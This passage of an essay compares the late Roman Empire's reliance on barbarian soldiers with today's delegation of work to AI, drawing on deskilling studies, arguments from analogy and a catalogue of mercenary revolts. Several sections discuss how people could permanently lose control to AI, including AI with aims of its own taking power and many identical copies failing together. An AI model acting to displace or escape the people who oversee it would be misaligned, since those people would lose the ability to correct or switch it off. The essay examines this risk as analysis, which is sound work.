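Aspar, an Alan by descent, lasted much longer. He held high commands from the 420s, and both Marcian, who became emperor in 450, and Leo, who succeeded him in 457, had once served under him. Leo spent years assembling soldiers whom Aspar did not control. He created a new palace guard, the excubitors, and brought in Isaurians, a mountain people. They were Roman subjects, but they had long raided their neighbours, and many people in the capital disliked them as much as they disliked Goths. Their leader, who took the name Zeno, gave Leo letters that seemed to show Aspar's son plotting with Persia. Zeno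 later married Leo's daughter.

In 471 Leo had Aspar and one of Aspar's sons killed in the palace. Valentinian III had killed Aetius 17 years earlier, and Aetius's followers murdered Valentinian within six months. When Aspar's followers attacked the palace, Leo's new guards fought them off.

Leo still had to deal with Aspar's Gothic allies in Thrace, who revolted under Theoderic Strabo. In 473 Leo made peace by giving Strabo a generalship and promising 2,000 pounds of gold a year. That was 144,000 *solidi*, more than the western treasury had lost when it cut the taxes of Numidia and Mauretania. The West never recovered from its losses in Africa, whereas the East could offer this sum just five years after paying for most of the failed expedition of 468.

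The Isaurians then became a problem themselves. Zeno became emperor in 474, lost Constantinople the next year, and regained it partly because Illus, an Isaurian general sent to besiege him, changed sides. Illus later rebelled against Zeno and held out in a mountain fortress for nearly four years. When Zeno died in 491, his widow passed over his brother and chose Anastasius, an elderly palace official. Anastasius expelled the Isaurians from the capital, stopped their yearly payments and fought them in their mountains until 498. He moved many of the survivors to Thrace.

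Bury credited Leo with a deliberate plan to balance Germanic soldiers with native ones. Brian Croke has argued more recently that Leo and Aspar fell out over whose family would inherit the throne. If Croke is right, the East's recovery was partly accidental. The recovery also took almost a century, from Gainas to the end of the Isaurian war, and was never complete. In 513 an officer named Vitalian led federate troops to the walls of Constantinople after the government had cut off their supplies.

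### How Zeno got rid of the Goths

Zeno inherited two Gothic armies in the Balkans, one under Strabo and the other under Theoderic, who would later rule Italy. He paid each to fight the other. In 478 Theoderic marched against Strabo, found that the reinforcements Zeno had promised were not there, and made peace with his rival. Strabo died in a riding accident in 481. In 484 Theoderic killed Strabo's son, with Zeno's encouragement, and took over most of his followers.

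This left Zeno facing one large Gothic army instead of two smaller ones, and in 487 it threatened the capital. He was lucky to have somewhere else to send it. The next year he sent Theoderic to Italy against Odoacer, which removed the most dangerous army in the Balkans without a battle there but brought Italy more than three years of war.

### What the East had that the West lacked

| | East | West |
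|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Egypt, Syria and most of Asia Minor kept paying | The government lost Africa and much of Gaul and Spain |
| Geography | The straits and Constantinople's walls kept Balkan armies out of the richest provinces | Invaders reached Gaul, Spain and finally Africa |
| Rival armies | Several field armies under generals of equal rank, then the excubitors and Isaurians | One supreme general over the rest |
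| Civilian government | Ministers in a secure capital could pay one commander to fight another | Ministers could remove a general but usually needed another to replace him |

Historians weigh these differences according to their view of the West. A. H. M. Jones thought the East survived mainly because it was less exposed to invasion and probably richer, and Heather's account of Africa supports this view. Liebeschuetz gives more weight to the civilian ministers. The differences also reinforced one another, since the sea protected the provinces whose taxes paid the rival armies. Gainas's failed attempt to cross on rafts shows how much the straits mattered. The East was also fortunate that Persia, the one power that could have attacked the rich provinces by land, stayed mostly at peace with it during the fifth century.

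Removing a general was easier than replacing his soldiers. Honorius's ministers removed one in 408 and Valentinian did so in 454, but neither had other soldiers ready, and the men they alienated became more dangerous. The eastern emperor Leo had another force, the money to pay it, and officials whose orders it would obey. Even so, each eastern success involved a massacre, a murder or a war, and the government usually came to depend on the force it had used.

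### Whether people keep the skill

With AI, the replacement could be another AI system or people who can still do the work. Researchers have begun to measure what people can do after the AI is switched off. The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen, and the centres used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6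 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suspected that the heavier workload caused the fall. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits.

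Two of the study's other results support that doubt. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the rate before the AI was introduced. If only their unaided skill had suffered, the assisted examinations should have matched or exceeded the old rate. Doctors also found advanced adenomas as often as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists among the reasons to call the finding contested. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed AI in medical diagnosis and concluded that studies like this one do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

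In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that addressed the question more directly by withdrawing the AI after doctors had used it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
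|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For both groups, the difference between the first and last columns was small enough to be due to chance. But the trial could have missed a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI had not helped those doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the end, which may have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. In that case, the lower rate in Poland would have come from a habit that wears off once the AI is gone.

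Experiments outside medicine suggest that how well people perform after losing access to AI depends largely on what they had asked it to do. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and a chatbot, then removed the chatbot without warning for the last three problems. These people solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The rules for excluding participants might have left weaker ones in the chatbot group, and when the researchers corrected this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In that experiment, people who had asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants were not paid more for correct answers, so a quarter of an hour with the chatbot may have reduced their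 effort more than their ability.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay about it, and allowed some of them to use AI. On a test without AI a week later, those students scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. Students who had used AI to write for them handed in better essays at first, but had no such advantage when they wrote alone.

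There is less evidence from workplaces. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes failed. When it did, workers who had used it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it was introduced. The paper also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, in which using AI improved senior lawyers' later unaided work but, on average, not junior lawyers'. The result for junior lawyers matters because an institution that wants to take its work back in 20 years will depend on people who are juniors now.

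Managers may not notice that their staff are losing skills while the AI is running. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had used AI on logic puzzles did worse alone than their assisted scores suggested, while people who had not used it improved on their earlier scores. A firm that judged its staff by their results with AI would therefore overestimate how well they could work without it.

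### Illustration: training people again

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an unused skill comes back if people lose the tool soon enough, but not if the skill has decayed too far. An example with invented numbers applies a similar idea to a profession with 100 experts. The profession stops training new experts when AI takes over, and loses 5% of those remaining each year. If people are later needed to do the work again, each expert can train one newcomer in five years. For simplicity, the example assumes that nobody retires during the retraining.

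| Years without training | Experts left | Time needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 5 years |
| 20 | 36 | 10 years |
| 40 | 13 | 15 years |

Even after 40 years, the profession can recover in 15, because each round of training doubles its numbers. The harder problem is getting through those 15 years, since the country needs some professionals, such as air traffic controllers, from the first day. It could keep the AI running while people train, but only if the AI is still safe to use and whoever controls it agrees. Recovery would be much harder once the last expert retired, though later generations might relearn the work from records.

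### Organisations that changed their minds

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its AI job cuts within weeks. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI system was answering calls. The staff's union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged the need for the jobs, apologised, and let the workers keep them. It did not publish the total cost, which included the overtime and the managers' time.

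The American property company Zillow bought houses at prices that its software helped to set, and in 2021 it found that it had paid too much for many of them. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in a single quarter, closed the business and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow could stop because nobody else needed it to buy houses, whereas a hospital or a tax office would have to keep working.

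The bank had all three things that Leo had. The workers were still there, the bank could easily afford them, and a union and a tribunal could put pressure on managers. If the bank had made the change five years earlier, most of those workers would have found other jobs by then. A firm in a more competitive industry may also find it harder to raise the money, since going back to human review could make it lose ground to its rivals every year.

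The Pentagon's replacement of Claude resembles Leo's use of the Isaurians. In both cases, one outside supplier replaced another and the need for a supplier remained, though the Pentagon's change did not require violence.

### When a loss is permanent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "enfeeblement" to mean people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they once did themselves. It also distinguishes between catastrophes that humanity can recover from and existential ones that it can't. In principle, an enfeebled society might or might not be able to recover.

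*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki (October 2026), sets two conditions for permanent human disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, and they have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Meaningful influence requires that people, through their institutions, can challenge important decisions, change the aims and replace the arrangements, but not that anyone check each decision an AI makes. People could therefore depend on AI for nearly everything and still have meaningful influence.

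The second condition is much harder to prove. People who have not recovered by some date may still recover later, so anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to explain what prevents each realistic way of reversing it. The Sienickis also warn that backups which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure or information. Leo could use Goths and Isaurians against each other because they had opposing interests. But two AI systems from different companies may run in the same data centres and share the same weaknesses, so a second supplier does not always provide a working backup.

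Their accounting of risk allows for a permanent loss without a catastrophe. The total chance of a permanent loss is the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it leads to such a loss, plus the chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe. If these three chances were 10%, 20% and 3%, to use invented figures, the total would be 5%. Counting only catastrophes would give 2%.

The Western Empire is hard to classify by this test because Roman rule returned to parts of it, but the institutions through which westerners had governed themselves did not. By 476 the western government could no longer raise an army, but the Eastern Empire still could. In 533 Justinian sent about 15,000 soldiers from Constantinople to Africa, and they destroyed the Vandal kingdom within a year. His armies then spent nearly two decades conquering Italy and ruined much of it. The loss of Africa was therefore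 reversed 65 years after the expedition of 468 had failed, even though most people in 476 would have had good reason to think it was final. Justinian ruled his conquests from the East, and the western government was never restored.

AI in late 2026 does not meet either condition. Companies have delayed their own models, courts can order them to change, and most employers still have people who know the work. Delegated functions could become harder to take back without anyone intending it, if firms stop training beginners, competition makes human staff unaffordable, or governments come to rely on automated police. An organisation can check how far this has gone as the Norwegian hospitals did, by switching the AI off for a while and measuring how well people manage. The test would have to last long enough to use up the work the AI had already done, and it would measure only the staff's skill,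 not whether the organisation could afford to leave the AI off.

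## What the Roman comparison supports and what it does not

Switching AI off for a while can show how well an organisation copes without it today, but nobody can test what several decades of delegation would do to a state. Roman history is one of the few places to look for evidence, but it is hard to know which parts of it would carry over to AI.

### How an argument from history works

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A Gothic cavalryman and a language model have almost nothing in common, so the comparison depends on whether the cavalryman's relation to an emperor was the same as the model's relation to a ministry.

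In its simplest form, the argument is that Rome handed its fighting to outsiders and lost its western state, so governments that are now handing their work to AI will lose control too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes two conditions, proposed by the philosopher Paul Bartha, that such an argument has to meet. There must be a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the known case, and reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

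In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But Reid did not know whether having a moon had anything to do with having life, so the moons added little to his case.

A shared feature can even count against the conclusion of an analogy. The eastern emperor Zeno could pay two Gothic armies to fight each other, and the Pentagon can choose between several AI companies. Having such alternatives makes a loss of control less likely. Similarly, microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life could exist on Mars, but the shared cold weakens the argument because cold hinders life. The argument is therefore stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica.

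The simple argument from Rome does not clearly meet Bartha's first condition, because historians disagree about whether reliance on barbarian soldiers caused the western state to fail. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warns that social scientists are drawn to historians whose accounts fit the theory they want to test. People can cite Liebeschuetz if they fear delegation or Heather if they do not, and have a respectable source either way. Lustick recommends studying the pattern of disagreement among historians instead of treating one account as the historical record.

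Governments also choose analogies badly. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong wrote that decision makers pick them "on the basis of superficial similarities", and Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, quotes him to help explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. FPRI (2016), an American foreign-policy institute, notes that hawks and doves both invoke Vietnam, while historians still dispute whether the United States could have fought the war more successfully. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* finds the same weakness in all reasoning by analogy, whether the decision is where to take a date for dinner or whether to invade Iraq. The superficial similarity with Rome is that a great power let outsiders do its work, but many great powers have done that, and most of them did not fall soon afterwards.

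### Choosing cases by how they ended

Political scientists know this last problem well. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates it with research on economic development. Researchers who wanted to explain rapid growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers while their economies were growing fastest, and many researchers concluded that this control helped growth.

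Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, where workers could organise and strike freely, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly under government control, or violence against workers was severe. She compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger group that included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. The researchers had not noticed that many poor countries repressed workers and stayed poor.

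The same mistake is easy to make with hired soldiers. Suppose 100 states hire foreign troops, another 100 rely on their own people, and ten in each group suffer an army revolt. Anyone who collects revolts by foreign troops will find ten vivid and true stories, even though hiring foreigners made no difference. They would find the same ten stories if 20 of the states with native armies had suffered revolts, in which case hiring foreigners would have been the safer choice.

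### Miller's mercenaries

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published an essay on thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could go wrong. He pairs each with historical precedents, and one group concerns hired forces that turned on their employers. Miller argues that a ruler who hands fighting, policing or tax collection to a force stronger than his own guards ends up worse off than if he had never hired it. The hired men are inside his defences and understand his supply lines, and only short contracts and fragile incentives keep them obedient. He thinks people may similarly give AI control of critical functions without fully tying its interests to theirs.

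Miller's ten examples include the Wagner Group's march on Moscow in 2023, the Germanic federates in post-Roman Britain, and the Praetorian Guard, which murdered one Roman emperor and auctioned the throne to another. He wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns that have already caused serious harm. Cases chosen for their bad endings can support that point, because a few real betrayals are enough to show that employers should guard against betrayal, but they can't show how often it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes analogies that make an idea worth investigating from those that make it more probable.

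Several of the employers on the list kept or regained control of their soldiers. Carthage defeated its mutinous mercenaries after more than three years of war. Twenty years later, Hannibal invaded Italy with an army of Africans, Spaniards and Gauls, and ancient writers marvelled that it never mutinied in some 15 years there. Wagner's column turned back within a day. The Janissaries, an Ottoman infantry corps, served the dynasty for more than four centuries before Mahmud II destroyed them in 1826, although they deposed and killed sultans during that time.

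Miller is right that soldiers can take over from a ruler who hired or bought them. In Egypt, slave cavalrymen called mamluks replaced the dynasty that had bought them. In Athens, a duke hired a company of Catalan soldiers and then tried to dismiss most of them without full pay. They killed him and took over. In both places, the soldiers were the strongest force in the country when they fell out with their ruler.

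### Hired Saxons in Britain

Miller tells the traditional version of the British story. After the Roman army left, British rulers hired Angles, Saxons and Jutes to fight off Pictish and Irish raiders, and settled them on good land in the east. When payments faltered, the soldiers revolted. Over the following generations they drove many Britons west or overseas and founded the Anglo-Saxon kingdoms.

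Nearly all of the first half of this story comes from one source, *Concerning the Ruin of Britain*, which the British monk Gildas wrote sometime between the late fifth and mid-sixth century to denounce the sins of his rulers. He relates that a council and a "proud tyrant" invited the Saxons in "like wolves into the sheep-fold". Synesius had used much the same image for the Goths at Constantinople. In Gildas's account, three ships came first and a larger party followed. The Saxons received monthly provisions, complained that these were too small, threatened to break the treaty, and then plundered the island from coast to coast.

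Gildas then describes a recovery, which Miller leaves out. The raiders went home, the surviving Britons gathered under a commander named Ambrosius Aurelianus, and the two sides fought with mixed success until the Britons won a major victory at the siege of Mount Badon. Gildas dates the siege to 44 years after the Saxons landed, at least in the usual translation. The cities still lay in ruins in his own day, but he wrote of "our foreign wars having ceased, but our civil troubles still remaining". The employers therefore suffered terribly but eventually regained control, according to the only account from near the time.

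Anglo-Saxon kings ruled most of what is now England by about 600. But hardly any written evidence survives for the decades between the revolt and then, so nobody can show that their kingdoms grew out of that one hired force. Even the date of the revolt is doubtful. Gildas places the invitation after an appeal for help that historians usually date to 446 or later, while a chronicle written in Gaul puts large parts of Britain under Saxon rule by 441. The Saxons in the three ships were also not the first Germanic soldiers to serve in Britain, since men from the lower Rhine had served there under Roman command for generations.

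Genetic evidence published in 2022 supports part of the traditional story and undermines another. It suggests that large numbers of women and men moved to Britain from around north-western Germany, beginning in the Roman period and continuing until the eighth century. It also shows that they married local people. Archaeologists have found the two groups buried near each other in the same new style. Immigration on that scale would have changed Britain even without the few soldiers a tyrant is said to have hired.

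The order of events matters most for the comparison with AI. The usurper Constantine III took troops from Britain to Gaul in 407, and the Britons threw out their Roman officials a couple of years later. If Gildas is right that the Britons invited the Saxons, they hired them because they had already lost their army.

### Foreign soldiers who stayed loyal

Under the early emperors, about half of the Roman army were auxiliaries, most of them not Roman citizens. They typically served for 25 years, and from about the middle of the first century they could expect citizenship when they left. Two dangerous revolts came from their ranks. Arminius, who destroyed three legions in AD 9, had commanded auxiliaries, and in 69 Julius Civilis led Batavian units from the Rhine delta into rebellion during a Roman civil war. For well over a century afterward, auxiliaries guarded the frontiers without another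 revolt on that scale, though they fought in civil wars alongside the legions.

Arminius and Civilis were nobles who led their own people close to home, and Rome seems to have become more careful about such arrangements after AD 70. Most auxiliaries served under state-appointed officers, drew regular pay, and waited for a reward that only the state could give. Barbarian-born regulars in the late Roman army had a similar position and record.

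Foreign soldiers have also been loyal in more recent times. When a Paris crowd attacked Louis XVI's palace in 1792, hundreds of his Swiss Guards died defending it, while many French National Guards joined the attackers. But picking out cases of loyal foreigners is as biased as picking out disloyal ones. The auxiliaries are better evidence because historians can follow the whole force over a long period and compare it with the federates of the same empire. That comparison is still imperfect, since the two forces served some 300 years apart and the early emperors could afford to pay on time. It suggests that an employer's risk depends heavily on who commands the hired force and who can cut off its pay. For AI, the equivalent would be who can change the system, inspect its work and switch it off.

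### Four claims about Rome

People who compare AI with the federates usually have one of four claims in mind. Historians support them to very different degrees.

| Claim | Accounts that support it | Accounts that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation caused the loss of capacity | Liebeschuetz, in part; Goffart | Heather, Ward-Perkins, Elton |
| Lost capacity caused delegation | Heather, Ward-Perkins; Halsall, who blames civil war | Liebeschuetz, in part |
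| Delegates need hostile aims to displace their employer | Synesius, Gildas | Halsall, Goffart |
| Formal authority can outlast real power | Wijnendaele, Bury | None of those discussed here |

If delegation itself ruined the western state, governments should limit what they hand to AI while they still have a choice, but delegation was probably a contributing cause at most. Liebeschuetz's account of the federates comes closest to showing that it ruined the state, and Goffart's tax shares would have weakened the emperor in a similar way. However, the East also hired barbarians and survived, and the West lost many of its regiments in battle. Doctors who have to work without AI are better evidence of whether it erodes human skill than Theodosius's army is.

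The reverse claim, that Rome delegated because it had already lost capacity, has more support. Heather and Halsall disagree about who wrecked the western army, but in both accounts its losses came before the dependence on barbarian soldiers. Halsall writes in *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe* that after Adrianople the Romans were "only too happy to employ" Goths. A law against hiring them would have shrunk Theodosius's army without giving him any more Roman recruits.

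If Rome relied on barbarian soldiers because it was already weak, the comparison would shift attention to what weakens an institution before it delegates to AI. A tax office that can't fill its vacancies will accept software on almost any terms, and restricting the software would not bring the staff back. Most delegation so far looks different, since the AI companies have handed over their coding while well supplied with money and talent. Weakness and delegation can also reinforce each other, if an office that is short of staff adopts AI and then stops training people. Knowing when each began would help to separate their effects, as it does for the fall in American white-collar employment.

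The Roman case undermines the third claim more than the others. Synesius and Gildas blamed the hostility of the barbarians, but on Halsall's account Alaric wanted a Roman command and sacked Rome only after failing to get one. Miller's list includes a peaceful example. In the early 1980s IBM licensed the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, then a small company, which kept the right to sell it to other manufacturers. Microsoft wanted to sell software, not to harm IBM, but it soon controlled the standard that the whole industry used, and IBM became one computer maker among many.

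AI systems that bear people no ill will could therefore still take power from them. But Alaric and Microsoft both wanted something for themselves. An AI that wants only what its user wants would be different, and no Roman emperor had such a delegate. The Roman evidence supports concern about AI with aims of its own, even mild ones, and about the companies that supply it. It can't settle whether people could lose control to AI that works as intended, on which Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Davidson.

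Historians largely agree on the fourth claim. Honorius and Valentinian III kept the title of emperor for decades while generals governed, and the connection Bartha asks for is easy to see. An emperor could legally dismiss his general but had nobody else to lead the army, and often no army that would follow anyone else. A minister who must approve an AI system's decisions could be in the same position if no one on the staff could do the work. A law that gives a person the final say is therefore weak evidence that the person decides anything.

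Their formal position as emperors still let Honorius and Valentinian get rid of Stilicho and Aetius, though neither emperor had a good replacement ready. A legal right to switch off an AI system is worth keeping for the same reason, and it would be much more useful if an alternative were ready.

### How AI differs from the federates

Federate leaders had followers and families to feed and house, and many of their revolts began with a demand for food, pay or land. AI systems have no families to support, so they lack this cause of revolt. But the same needs also let emperors bargain with the federates. In 416 the Goths agreed to fight for Rome largely because a Roman blockade had left them hungry and the government offered grain. Nobody could make that offer to a language model, though people could cut off its electricity. The companies that build AI do have leaders and needs, so they resemble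 a federate king more closely than their models do. The Pentagon's dispute over Claude, for example, was with Anthropic, the company that builds it.

Barbarians could also become Romans. Bileta describes army service as a way for men of any origin to present themselves as proper Romans, and military families intermarried with the imperial house. Claudian told Stilicho that Rome rejoiced to have him as a citizen. Assimilation was probably the Empire's best protection against its own soldiers, and it worked slowly, through careers, marriages and children.

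AI developers try to do something similar through training. They have far more direct influence over a model than any emperor had over a recruit, but they cannot reliably confirm which goals it has learned. The difference makes AI safer only if training works at least as well as upbringing and ambition did.

Finding that an old remedy may not carry over can be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and found that many of their uses of the comparison did not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Some works borrowed concepts that helped describe the differences precisely. Others learned from failures, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it seemed designed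 to preserve American dominance. The Roman comparison can supply similar concepts and warnings, even to someone who doubts that it can predict anything.

A more serious difference is that everyone in power in the Roman case still needed ordinary people. The Empire was especially willing to admit barbarian families who would farm abandoned land and pay tax on it, according to *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe*. The kings who replaced the emperors needed peasants just as much. A farmer in Gaul might hand over his grain to a Goth instead of a Roman official, but the Goth would go hungry if the farmer starved or ran away. Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which no ruler has that reason for restraint. If they are right, the Roman comparison understates the danger. For now, employers and governments still need people, so on this point the comparison fits 2026 better than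 it fits the world they predict.

Another difference is that the loser in Rome was a government, not humanity as a whole. Senators in Italy kept their estates under Odoacer, and the runaway slaves who joined Alaric may have been glad to see the old order weaken. The eastern empire also survived, and it sent an army to Africa 57 years after the western state failed. If one ministry or one country lost control of its AI, others could help it in the same way. If people everywhere lost control, no outside power would be left to help. This makes the worst outcome of delegating to AI much worse than anything that happened in the fifth century, though it gives no reason to think that outcome more likely.

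Finally, the makers of AI can copy, retrain and withdraw it. Theodosius could not turn one loyal Goth into 10,000, or correct a disloyal army overnight. A developer that finds a fault in a model can correct every copy it runs, which is a large advantage over Rome. But copying also creates a risk, because thousands of identical systems might all fail in the same way on the same day, whereas emperors could play Gothic leaders off against each other. A company can also run as many copies of a model as it has computers for, while the Vandals had perhaps 20,000 warriors when they reached Africa and needed a generation to raise more.

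The power to withdraw a model usually belongs to its maker, not to those who depend on it. A hospital or an army that relies on a supplier's model could lose it over a commercial dispute as well as a fault. However, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer can no longer withdraw the model from anyone who has kept a copy.
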